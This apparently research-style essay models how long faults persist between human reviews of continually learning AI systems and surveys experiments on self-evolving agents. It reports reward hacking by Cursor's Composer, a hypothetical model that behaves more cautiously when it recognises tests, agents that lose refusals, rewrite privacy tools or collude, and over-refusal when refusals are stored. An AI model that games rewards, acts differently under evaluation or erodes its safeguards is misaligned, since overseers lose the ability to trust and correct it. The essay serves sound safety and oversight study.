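A simple model can separate the gaps that "slack" combines. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real developer. Suppose reviewers check a learning system every T days, and a fault is equally likely to appear at any time between two reviews. Each review catches the fault with probability p, regardless of how many earlier reviews missed it. Once caught, the fault takes L days to correct.

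On average, the first review comes T/2 days after the fault appears. Catching the fault takes 1/p reviews on average, so the reviews after the first add T(1/p − 1) days. With the time for correction, the fault lasts on average

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) + L = T(1/p − 1/2) + L days.

If reviews are monthly and catch half of all faults, and correction takes a week, a fault lasts an average of 30 × 1.5 + 7 = 52 days. If the system learns twice as fast, the fault still lasts 52 days, but the system learns as much in that time as it used to in 104 days.

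| Case | T | p | L | Average days a fault lasts | Progress meanwhile, in days at the original speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 0.5 | 7 | 52 | 52 |
| Learner twice as fast | 30 | 0.5 | 7 | 52 | 104 |
| Each review catches half as many faults | 30 | 0.25 | 7 | 112 | 112 |
| Twice as many reviews, each half as likely to catch a fault | 15 | 0.25 | 7 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Learner twice as fast, and every review catches every fault | 30 | 1 | 7 | 22 | 44 |

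In this example, halving the quality of review does slightly more damage than doubling the learner's speed. Quality can matter as much as frequency. If a developer doubles the number of reviews without hiring anyone, and each hurried review catches half as many faults, the average duration rises from 52 days to 59.5. Perfect monthly reviews would more than make up for a learner twice as fast.

However, better review cannot compensate for every increase in speed. If the system learns ten times as fast, it makes as much progress during the week needed for correction as it previously made in 70 days, which is more than the 52 days at the starting point. No improvement in T or p can reverse that. At such speeds, the developer also has to shorten the correction or stop the system during it.

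### Faults that hide, changes that stay and reviews that block

In the model, all faults are equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that reviews catch half of the kinds of fault with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average probability is still 0.5, but the easy faults last about 25 days and the hard ones 292, so the average duration is 159 days instead of 52. A developer who estimated p by planting easy faults would wrongly expect faults to last about 25 days. Reviews cannot catch the fault in the maze agent that has encountered only red doors, so its p is zero.

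The probability can also fall as the system learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After passing its safety tests, CodeBot begins to *drift*, gradually moving away from the behaviour its developers checked. Users often have legitimate reasons to push back when it refuses a request, so it learns to refuse less often, even though no one has attacked it. It may also learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions typical of a test and behave more cautiously in response. Testing it more often could make this worse, because it would learn from the tests too.

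If p, the chance that a review catches a fault, started at 0.5 and halved after each review, about 29 percent of faults would never be caught, and the average duration of a fault would be infinite. An AI that hid its faults on purpose could make p fall even faster. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that without a conceptual breakthrough, the kind of AI he expects in future will scheme and pursue its goals with callous indifference to people, including its programmers.

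CodeBot is hypothetical. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after release, had not yet arrived at scale in the leading models. But a high p measured on a fixed model would be poor evidence about one that keeps learning. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many existing techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single static base model.

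Among other measures, the Initiative proposes setting a limit on drift and re-evaluating the system automatically whenever it moves too far from the state that evaluators tested. The timing of reviews would then depend on how much the system had changed instead of on the calendar. In the example, a learner that became twice as fast would get a review every 15 days, and a fault would last 29.5 days on average. In that time, the learner would make as much progress as it used to make in 59 days, compared with 104 days under monthly reviews. The benefit depends on measuring drift in a way that detects dangerous changes, since a small change in the weights could matter more than a large one.

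Correction may also take far longer than a week, or be impossible. If an assistant finds harmful instructions in a document it looks up, its developers can delete the document. If it has learned a harmful pattern through changes to its weights, they have no reliable way to remove just that pattern. They could go back to a saved copy from before the fault, if they knew when the fault began, but they would lose everything the system had learned since. In the starting example, that is an average of 45 days of learning by the time a review catches the fault. Going back would not undo the system's actions either. If CodeBot has put a security hole into a customer's software and a thief has used it to copy medical records, the patients have been harmed even if faults are short on average.

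Suppose that reviews are blocking, so that nothing the system learns goes into use until it has passed one, and that developers withdraw a faulty part while they correct it. A fault then does no harm while it waits for its first review or while developers are correcting it. The average time it spends in use falls to T(1/p − 1) days, which is 30 days if reviews catch half of all faults and 90 if they catch a quarter. Blocking cuts the time by 22 days in both cases, which is 42 percent of the original 52 days but only 20 percent of the original 112. It therefore helps proportionally more when reviews catch more faults, and with perfect reviews no fault would reach users.

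The drawback of review is that it delays improvements. With monthly reviews, an improvement waits 15 days on average before anyone can use it, and a faster learner has more improvements waiting. If reviewers hurry to keep up, like the building inspector, p is likely to fall, which removes some of the benefit. If they spend more hours reviewing instead, review increasingly sets the pace of the whole process, as Amdahl's law predicts for any process in which one part does not speed up.

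## How much AI systems learn between human checks

How much damage a fault can do in a month between reviews depends on how an AI system learns during that month. Developers adjust a model's weights during training, agents rewrite their own notes and instructions while people use them, and at least one company retrains a released model several times a day on its users' reactions. These kinds of learning differ in how long a change lasts and in who, if anyone, sees it before it takes effect.

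### Training on text and on checked answers

In *pre-training*, the first stage of a language model's training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million, with one adjustment per batch, the run takes a million adjustments. Over 90 days, that is about one every eight seconds. An engineer who examined the model once a day would find about 11,000 new adjustments each time. Each adjustment starts from the weights the previous one left, so what the model learns persists.

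Reinforcement learning usually follows. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form for agents. The model attempts a task, and a program checks the outcome, for instance by running tests on code. The score is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. People write both the tasks and the checks, which is slow. Generating the data for AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which agents practise, took five months of human effort.

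Many such methods let the model attempt the same task several times and learn from the differences in score. If the model succeeds with probability p and makes G attempts, all the scores are the same with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ,

and then the attempts teach it nothing. With eight attempts at a task that the model solves 5 percent of the time, this happens in about 66 percent of cases. For a task it solves half the time, it happens in less than 1 percent. Two training runs with the same number of steps can therefore contain very different amounts of learning.

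### Systems that set their own tasks

In *self-play*, a model learns by playing against a copy of itself or by solving problems that it or a partner model has written. According to *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), the recent systems Absolute Zero and R-Zero write their own reasoning problems and improve through automatic checks, without supplied training data. Most such work is in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

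Liu and colleagues extend the idea to agents that act in simulated homes, science experiments and apps. They train two models, a proposer and a solver. The proposer first explores the simulation, then describes a task and carries it out. The software saves the final state, along with intermediate states that the proposer labels as subtasks. The solver then starts from the same point and sees only the task description. It gets a full score if it reaches the saved final state, and otherwise a score equal to the fraction of subtasks it completed. These partial scores let the solver learn even when every attempt fails.

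Part of the proposer's reward is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the solver's success rate, so this part is highest for tasks that the solver completes half the time. The two models take turns training, so the tasks can change as the solver improves. On AppWorld, an agent with 30 billion parameters completed 59.67 percent of the test tasks after training this way, compared with 62.65 percent after training on tasks that took people months to write.

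A model can also train on problems it writes itself after a user has asked it something. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) give a model a hard programming problem and let it write simpler, related ones. In one example, the hard problem concerns the greatest common divisors of groups of K numbers from a list. The model first writes a problem that asks for the largest integer that divides at least K of the numbers. It trains on these simpler problems before attempting the original.

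This training changes only two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the main model, one for writing problems and one for solving them. The share of correct submissions rose by 35 percentage points on difficult problems from a programming benchmark, even when nothing was available to check answers to the original problem. The method did not help on problems the model had almost no chance of solving to begin with. It starts each new target problem with an empty history, so what the model learns from one problem carries over to the next only if someone keeps the adapters.

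### Learning after release

Many agents have fixed weights and still learn during use. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studies *self-evolving agents*, which rewrite parts of themselves based on experience. These agents can change their standing instruction files, how they store and retrieve memories, or their tools and skills (reusable procedures for particular jobs). An agent first logs what it has learned from a task and the feedback on it, then adds some of those lessons to its files. As a result, it may behave differently on the next task, and sometimes less safely. Builders like this approach partly because it works with commercial models whose weights they cannot access.

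Agents on Anthropic's commercial Managed Agents platform write to a memory store as they work, and over many sessions the store fills up with duplicates and contradictions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called dreaming to deal with this. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Dreams*, a Claude model reads the memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, which takes from minutes to a few hours. It then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added, leaving the old store unchanged.

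Developers can review new memories before they take effect, or let them take effect automatically and review them later. Mistakes in memory are also easier to undo than mistakes in a model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a log records which agent and session a memory came from, and developers can restore earlier versions. But several agents can share one memory store, so a bad lesson from a single session may reach all of them before anyone reads it.

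ChatGPT has a similar process, in which the user is the reviewer. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds a picture of each user from many conversations and revises it over time. For example, it changes a planned trip to Singapore to a past trip once the date has passed. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, and OpenAI suggests asking the model for more detail. Users therefore check the model's memory largely through its own description of it.

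In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found that continual learning was not yet happening at scale. OpenAI designed its new memory system for hundreds of millions of users, so continual learning is now reaching that scale, at least through memory.

Weights can change after release too. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor updates its model, Composer. (Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that SpaceX has since renamed the tool Grok Build.) Software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the weights using these rewards. The new version replaces the old one if automated tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

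The cycle is fast because training works best on data from the model being trained, and a slow cycle would leave developers correcting habits the model no longer had. In a comparison on live users, the method increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many weight adjustments each cycle contains, or whether a person inspects each new version.

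| Inner loop | What changes | One step | Carry-over | What corrects it | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The weights | One batch of text, about eight seconds in the example above | Into all later training | Prediction error on text the developer chose | When the developer decides; schedules mostly not public |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | The weights | One round of attempts; the time depends on the task | Into the released model | Checks that people wrote | While writing tasks and checks; later inspections mostly not public |
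| Self-set tasks (Liu and colleagues) | The weights of proposer and solver | One round of proposing or solving | Into later training | Saved states from the proposer's own run | While designing the simulation, rewards and filters |
| Training on one user's problem (Yoshiyama and colleagues) | Two adapters | One round of problems and attempts | Only if someone keeps the adapters | Programs the model wrote | No human check within the method |
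| Agent memory (Anthropic) | Stored notes | Writes during a session; minutes to a few hours for a dream | To later sessions and any agent sharing the store | The model's judgement, under the developer's instructions | Before or after the memory takes effect, as the developer chooses |
| ChatGPT memory (OpenAI) | What the system stores about a user | A background update | To that user's later chats | Later conversations and the user's corrections | When the user opens the summary |
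| Weight updates after release (Jackson and colleagues) | The weights | About five hours per version | Into the next version | Users' reactions and automated tests | Not public |

### A speed ratio from published figures

Based on Cursor's figures, up to about 33 new versions of Composer could go live between an engineer's weekly inspections. For agent memory, a developer who ran one dream a night on 100 sessions and read the result every Friday would be checking lessons from 700 sessions at a time.

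Counting tokens gives a much larger ratio. "Billions" means at least two billion tokens per version of Composer, more than the 1.26 billion brain updates per generation in Pope's calculation. By that count, a commercial product has already passed the ratio he thought no developer would choose. However, a token is not a brain update, and some of the tokens come from users rather than the model. A more serious problem is that the tokens are spread across many separate sessions. If a session contains 100,000 tokens, two billion tokens make 20,000 sessions, and under this method no session benefits from another until the weights change. The longest unbroken stretch of learning is then 100,000 tokens, whereas a human brain makes its 1.26 billion updates one after another.

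The total number of tokens matters more for review. Two billion tokens are roughly 1.5 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 100,000 hours to read them, so keeping up with a five-hour cycle would take 20,000 people. Human reviewers can look at samples and summary statistics, but they can't read all the text the model is learning from.

### Who writes the signal

In the imagined pre-training run, the model changes 11,000 times between daily inspections, but every change reduces an error that the developers defined, on text that they selected. If the model gets worse at predicting that text, later steps correct this within seconds or minutes. Natural selection makes no such corrections during an organism's lifetime, so taking many gradient steps between inspections does not by itself put developers in the same position.

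Natural selection did, however, give the brain signals such as pain and the taste of sugar, which also act throughout life. Developers can aim their signal more directly at what they want, and rewrite it quickly when it turns out to be wrong.

The Composer model often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Its developers at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not count against it. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

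Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the developers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. In both cases the fast outer loop was part of the problem, because each update reinforced the trick, and more frequent updates would have led the model to learn it sooner. It helped that people could find the flaw in the signal and remove it, though Jackson and colleagues don't say how long this took.

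The developers argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use because real users complain, whereas a simulation just gives the cheating model a higher score. This is convincing for faults that users notice, such as an edit that never arrives, but working code with a security hole might still please the user and earn a reward. The developers also expect agents to work for hours before returning to the user, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user would be judging finished work.

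The developer has less control over the training signal when the system chooses its own tasks. Liu and colleagues reward the proposer for medium difficulty, subtasks and a variety of actions. None of these rewards depends on whether a task is worth learning. The subtask reward could also encourage the proposer to mark the same achievement several times, so the designers added a rule that rejects tasks with redundant subtasks. Otherwise they rely on simple filters, such as requiring every object named in a task to appear in the proposer's own attempt.

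*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to guide the proposer better by rewarding a task if training on it would move the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on a set of reference tasks. In programming, where the reference tasks came from outside the system, this did better than Absolute Zero's method. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the references were proofs that the solver had already found. The proposer also saw some of them as examples, so it could learn to copy them. Software had verified all of these proofs, so this failure was entirely in the choice of what to practise.

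Human control weakens further when the system also grades its own work. Yoshiyama and colleagues have the model write a program first and then a problem statement to fit it. The program's output counts as the right answer. This keeps questions and answers consistent, and the filter removes programs that crash, run too long or always give the same output. But if the program mishandles lists with repeated numbers and the problem statement doesn't mention this, the solver will lose marks for handling them correctly. The user's original problem still influences which exercises the model writes, but no one checks the answers to those exercises against what a person wanted.

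Memory often has no numerical score. During a dream, a model decides which events count as lessons, and developers can steer it only in general terms, such as by telling it to focus on coding style. According to Anthropic, an instruction to change a particular sentence usually has no effect, so developers have to edit the new store directly. A feature called outcomes gives them some control over the agent's work itself. They write a description of good work, and a separate model grades each attempt against it without seeing the agent's reasoning. If the work falls short, the grader points out what to change and the agent tries again, so no person has to look at each attempt. In Anthropic's tests, this raised success rates by up to 10 percentage points.

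### Whether a long chain of thought is like a lifetime

One reader asked whether very long chains of thought come close to meeting Pope's three conditions, and there is a reasonable case that they do. A model working on a hard problem may write tens of thousands of words of reasoning, trying out plans and dropping those that fail, before any training step. If training rewards only the right answer, the objective doesn't include human values, as in Pope's first condition. Usually nobody intervenes while the model is reasoning, which resembles his third.

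The reply disputes the resemblance on two grounds. One is that training can act on the reasoning itself, while natural selection can't act directly on an organism's thoughts. If a model reaches the right answer by a method its developers dislike, they can in principle penalize the passage where it chose that method.

The other is that the model starts every chain with everything training has put into its weights, whereas a new generation of animals starts from a blank state. The weights include some representation of human values, which may influence the reasoning even when the reward doesn't depend on them.

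The importance of the first point depends on whether developers train on the contents of a model's reasoning. The reader who gave the reply thinks they shouldn't, regardless of the comparison with evolution. A model that loses marks for describing a shortcut may learn to take it without describing it, and reviewers would then learn less from its reasoning. Developers who avoid this by scoring only the final answers act a little more like natural selection, but they can still read the reasoning and change the tasks or the scoring in response, as long as models reason in words.

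The second point holds for bad habits as well as good values, since both stay in the weights from one chain to the next. It also leaves open what counts as a lifetime. If it is a single chain, the lifetime is short, and whatever the model discovered is lost at the end unless something records it. If it is all the chains in a training run, the model learns for much longer, but gradient descent corrects it many times. Unlike the human case, neither version has both a long lifetime and no corrector.

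Memory after release can bring the two closer together. Suppose an agent reasons for an hour, finds a way around an obstacle and saves it as a note. That night a dream merges the note into a store that fifty other agents read the next morning. In Pope's algebra, the fraction f of learning that passes on is no longer zero, and the discovery has spread without a gradient step, so the training signal never acted on it. A bad workaround stays in use until a later dream drops it or someone reads the store.

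## Experiments on agents that learn from their own experience

Several research groups have let AI agents learn without human correction and compared how safely they behaved before and after. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word *misevolution* for learning that changes an agent in ways its developers did not intend, with undesirable or harmful results. It tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to do a task. Other studies were narrower. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that discover that a bad habit is rewarded. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether harmless experience alone can make an agent less safe. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents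 learned only from what they had produced themselves. Das and colleagues compared each learning agent with an otherwise identical agent that could not learn.

| Study | Model | What could change | Learning steps | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Two Qwen2.5-7B models | Weights | 200 training steps | Share of safe responses to harmful requests fell gradually |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Memory | 3 rounds of programming tasks | Refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code, then 54.4% |
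| Shao and colleagues | Eight models | Tools | 1 task, then a second that could reuse the tool | No measure before; 65.5% of second tasks unsafe |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Workflow | 20 rounds | Refused 36.3% of requests for malicious code, then 5.6% |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, trained to use a tool | History in the prompt | 5 rounds | Used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems, then 17.2% |
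| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Memory | 106 tasks | Carried out 37% of harmful browser tasks, then 51% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Memory | Over 800 tasks | Unsafe in about 52% of web test cases, then just over 55% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Weights | 20 rounds | Harmfulness under attack, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.6 to 4.1 |
| Das and colleagues | Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, GPT 5.6 Luna | Instructions, memory or tools | 5 tasks | Failed 32% of safety tests, against 24% for the twins |

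The tests differ too much to compare the sizes of these changes, but nearly all of them go in the same direction, even though the agents were learning from ordinary tasks.

### Harmless lessons

Zhao and colleagues had each agent judge its own work and store short lessons after every task, without changing its weights. Before the next task, the software added the three most relevant lessons to the prompt. The agents practised on ordinary tasks, either on realistic copies of websites or in a simulated home, and then received harmful requests. One request was to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and turn the clock on. The agent's lessons for this request were to concentrate on the objects a task needs, to locate an object before using it, and not to worry about a few unnecessary steps.

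These lessons are all about getting the job done, and none of them is dangerous advice. Annotators examined cases in which lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and in most of them the lessons had supplied steps for carrying out a task. In some of the remaining cases, the agent had previously failed to carry out the request because its output was badly formatted, and the lesson fixed the format. Those cases look more like a gain in skill than a loss of caution. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the simulated home, the format fix was the main cause in 39 percent of cases. A reviewer who had tested such an agent before it learned could have mistaken its formatting failures for caution.

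A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour regardless of its content, so the researchers also tried prompts of the same length with no lessons. GPT-4o then carried out 38 of the 100 harmful browser tasks, compared with 37 originally and 51 with lessons. Length alone therefore does not explain the rise, although the padding was not quite neutral. It elaborated on the agent's original instructions and may have made some agents more careful. Claude's rate in the simulated home, for example, fell from 30.1 to 26.8 percent with padding, while lessons raised it to 36.8 percent.

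An agent can also store its refusals. When Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agent's practice and saved its refusals as lessons, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused too readily. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself. This raised its refusal rate for malicious code requests from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, compared with 99.4 percent without memories.

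The timing of the decline matters for scheduling reviews. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated home, unsafe behaviour rose soon after learning began and then stayed high. Shao and colleagues tested a simulated customer-service agent every 10 rounds for 100 rounds, and it behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings. This one history, with only ten questions per test, shows that an agent can pass five reviews in a row and fail the sixth because of a single customer, but it doesn't show how common such collapses are.

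In a larger set of tests, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, choosing past actions that had earned good feedback but would be wrong in the new case. A medical agent with memories of earning good feedback for reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models acted against the interests of users or other affected people in more than 60 percent of cases, and never did so without the memories. This is good evidence that misleading memories can steer a strong model, but the tests don't show how often an agent would write such memories itself.

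### Habits that pay

Han and colleagues gave agents an incentive to solve easy mathematics problems without a coding tool. Agents lost 0.7 units for using the tool on a problem and 0.2 for reasoning alone, while a correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agents first saw easy problems, which they could usually solve without the tool, and then hard ones. The more easy problems they had seen, the less they tended to use the tool on hard problems, where it was often worth using.

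This working habit is bad but not dangerous. The experiment also tested whether earlier training protects against it. The researchers had trained one version of the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded tool use. At first, this version used the tool on 57.3 percent of hard problems, compared with 45.2 percent for the untrained model. After five rounds, it used the tool on 17.2 percent, compared with 24.8 percent for the untrained model, and it also solved fewer of the problems.

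In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by, for example, 20 percent; otherwise each colluder lost 20 percent. Over three rounds, collusion spread when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures discouraged it when six or eight were needed. The agents moved towards whichever choice had left them with more capital, and in half of these settings that was the honest one, so learning from experience doesn't always make agents behave worse.

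### Weights, tools and workflows

Safety declined most gradually when training changed the models' weights. Shao and colleagues trained two small models with Absolute Zero, in which a model writes and solves its own programming problems, and tested them every ten steps. The models became gradually less safe over the 200 steps, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one model trained this way, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its starting level. However, several of the models were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They may have had less safe behaviour to lose, and that behaviour may have been less firmly established.

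The tool test covered a single act of learning. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack archive files for a harmless job, then use it on an archive built to overwrite a system's password file. The agents handled the second job unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. The test had no comparison group that wrote new code for the second job, so nobody can tell how much of this came from reusing the tool and how much from the models' usual security errors.

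The cause was easier to find with workflows. After 20 rounds of an automatic search for better results on programming tasks, an agent's workflow was to write three solutions to each task and pick the best one. This is sensible for ordinary programming, and a reviewer who read the workflow would have seen nothing wrong with it. But when somebody asked for malicious code, the agent tended to pick the most detailed solution, which was also the most harmful.

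### Whether learning is the cause

An agent that fails a safety test after learning might have failed it without learning, since the same model can act differently on two attempts at the same task. Das and colleagues controlled for this by giving the same tests to a second agent that used the same model but could not change itself. The learning agent first did five everyday tasks as a personal assistant, with feedback after each attempt. The researchers then switched off its learning and gave it five safety tests, each of which could be completed safely.

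In their main result, the learning agents failed 316 of 720 tests and their twins failed none. The twins had no failures because the researchers searched for tests that the learner would fail and the twin would pass. The result therefore proves that such failures exist, but not that they are common. A better comparison includes all the tests tried during the search, 3,435 for each kind of agent. Learners failed 1,105 and twins failed 833, a difference of about eight percentage points. The difference may be smaller in ordinary use, since the researchers were still looking for tests that the learner would fail.

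Without the twins, a study would have attributed far too many of the learning agents' failures to experience. Both agents failed on 591 tests, so more than half of the learners' failures also occurred without any learning. On another 242 tests, only the twin failed.

In the main result, failures were most common among agents that could change their tools. One agent rewrote a tool that had blacked out private details by default so that it did so only on request. Software that monitored the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5 stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked less well on failures caused by rewritten tools, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool.

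Tests of this kind are new. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmarks that covered threats that build up across sessions.

### The argument about closed societies

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that a society of agents that keeps learning in complete isolation from people cannot stay safe. Their argument begins with information. Let π\* stand for the outputs people would want from a safe system, and Θₜ for the agents' weights after t rounds of learning. If the agents train only on their own outputs, whatever Θₜ₊₁ contains about π\* must have come through Θₜ. It follows that

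I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Scribes who copy a manuscript from earlier copies are in the same position, since they can lose a line but cannot recover it without the original.

Agents might lose a safe behaviour because it is too rare to appear in every round of training. If the behaviour makes up a share p of the agents' outputs and each round uses N samples, the probability that a round contains no examples of it is (1 − p)ᴺ. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs will be missing from about 61 percent of rounds with 5,000 samples. Those rounds do not reinforce the behaviour, and Wang and colleagues assume that it will then tend to fade.

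This does not prove that safety must decline, because the inequality also holds if nothing is ever lost. The fading is an assumption, and the conclusion applies only once the agents' outputs have started to concentrate on a narrower range. Agents that retain information about what people want could use it to select training examples, as in Constitutional AI, and this might preserve the rare behaviours. The safety measure is also strict, because it counts any departure from π\*. Agents that gave only safe answers, but fewer kinds of them, would score as less safe.

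The premise of complete isolation rarely holds either. Cursor's model learns from the reactions of real users, and its developers rewrote its rewards when it began to cheat. Wang and colleagues take their examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These include agents founding a religion called Crustafarianism and one agent posting what it presented as a secret access key. These selected posts don't establish how common such behaviour was, or that any agent retrained on what it read.

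The experiment with Qwen3-8B comes closer to the premise. The model's harmfulness score started high because the researchers used an attack designed to make the model comply. A version that learned through memory became unsafe more slowly but lost truthfulness faster. No group of agents received outside correction, so the experiment cannot show that isolation caused the decline. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the agents with the original model every N rounds and undoing changes that go too far, but did not test this.

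### Simulated drift and equations for drift

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows, modelling the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models. The simulated agents drifted detectably after a median of 73 interactions, which would probably be the most useful number for planning reviews if it came from real agents. Teams of agents that had drifted succeeded at 50.6 percent of their tasks, compared with 87.3 percent for stable teams. Three countermeasures together reduced drift by 81.5 percent. Both the time to drift and the effect of the countermeasures depend on the assumptions built into the simulation, so neither figure is evidence about real agents.

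Equations can still clarify what reviewers would need to measure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats alignment as a quantity τ between 0 and 1. With V for the effort people put into verification and d for the pressure to drift, its equation is

dτ/dt = V(1 − τ) − dτ,

where the d in the last term is the drift pressure. Without verification, alignment decays exponentially towards zero. With constant verification, it settles at V/(V + d). If V and d are equal, that is one half. If drift then becomes twice as strong, alignment falls to one third unless people also double their effort. But verification in this model is continuous, so the equation has no review interval to vary. The decay to zero also doesn't match Zhao and colleagues' agents, whose unsafe behaviour levelled off.

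Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, do include a review interval. They model reliability as a random walk, which moves up or down unpredictably each week. If the variance of these movements is q per week and the uncertainty just after a review is P₀, the uncertainty s weeks later is P₀ + qs. A review goes out of date when this reaches D², where D is the smallest change the company cares about, so it remains useful for

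s = (D² − P₀)/q weeks.

The model was fitted to data from Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews between March and August 2026, in batches about two weeks apart. After about five weeks, the uncertainty grew as large as the biggest change seen at a software release. The five-week estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden shifts. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the 0.53 by which Zara improved over the whole period. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores hid much of that improvement.

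Zhang and Esposito also derive the cheapest interval between reviews. If a review costs c and κ is the cost of acting on uncertain information, it is approximately

h\* = √(2c/κq).

If q doubles, a review goes out of date in about half the time, but the cheapest interval between reviews shrinks by only 29 percent, for instance from 14 days to 10. A company that minimizes its costs would therefore accept more uncertainty as its agent became less stable. Assuming a random walk may also be too optimistic for an agent that teaches itself, because the ups and downs of a random walk partly cancel out, whereas most of the self-learning agents in these experiments moved in one direction.

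### From learning steps to days

GPT-4o's rise from 37 to 51 harmful tasks took 106 harmless ones. A personal assistant that does 20 tasks a day would complete that many in a little over five days. Zara conducts between 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week. If an agent with that much traffic stored lessons from every session in one shared memory, it would complete 106 sessions in 12 to 33 minutes. Between fortnightly reviews, it would learn from at least 64,000 sessions.

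The decline would not continue at the same rate. If it did, GPT-4o would carry out every harmful task in the test after fewer than 500 lessons, whereas Qwen3-32B became only about three points worse on a different test over more than 800 lessons. The damage also depends on how often people make harmful requests. If one session in 1,000 contains a harmful request, 64,000 sessions contain 64 such requests, and a rise of 14 percentage points means that the agent carries out about nine more of them.

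More frequent reviews might not help much here. If a reviewer wiped the agent's memory every day, then at the slower pace of use the agent could return to its less safe level in 33 minutes and stay there for the other 98 percent of the day. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to change which lessons the agent stores or how it uses them. The formula for how long a fault lasts would be too optimistic for a fault that returns soon after every correction, because it assumes that faults appear at random times between reviews.

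### The missing experiment

None of these experiments included a human reviewer, so they measured what happens without correction. Most were short. Five tasks or 20 rounds may be too few to show rare incidents such as the costly refund, and even 800 tasks are less than a day's work for a busy service. Many of the models were small or more than a year old. Newer ones might resist bad lessons better or learn them faster, and the results so far do not show which. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the safest model throughout the browser test, but its rate of harmful actions still rose by about a third.

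A direct test of review speed would keep the model, the memory system and the order of tasks the same and vary only the review interval. Reviewers might check some agents after every 10 tasks, others after 100 or 1,000, and a last group never. They could delete lessons and restore earlier versions. In one half of the experiment, every review would be the same length. In the other half, each reviewed group would get the same total review time, so more frequent reviews would have to be shorter. The researchers would measure safety with separate tests that the agents could not learn from, and would include otherwise identical agents that did not learn. With four groups and ten runs of 1,000 tasks per group, each half would need 40,000 tasks, which is less than two weeks of Zara's traffic at the slower pace.

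If unsafe behaviour rises within the first few tasks, agents reviewed after 100 tasks should look much like agents reviewed after 1,000. If unsafe behaviour comes from rare incidents, the damage should grow roughly in proportion to the interval between reviews. The experiment could also compare blocking review with after-the-fact review.

Zhang and Esposito's study comes closest because it has real reviewers, repeated reviews and an agent at work. But the agent, Zara, does not teach itself, and the company did not vary the interval between reviews as an experiment. The changes that the company's records don't explain may come from unlogged settings, updates to the underlying models or a different mix of candidates.

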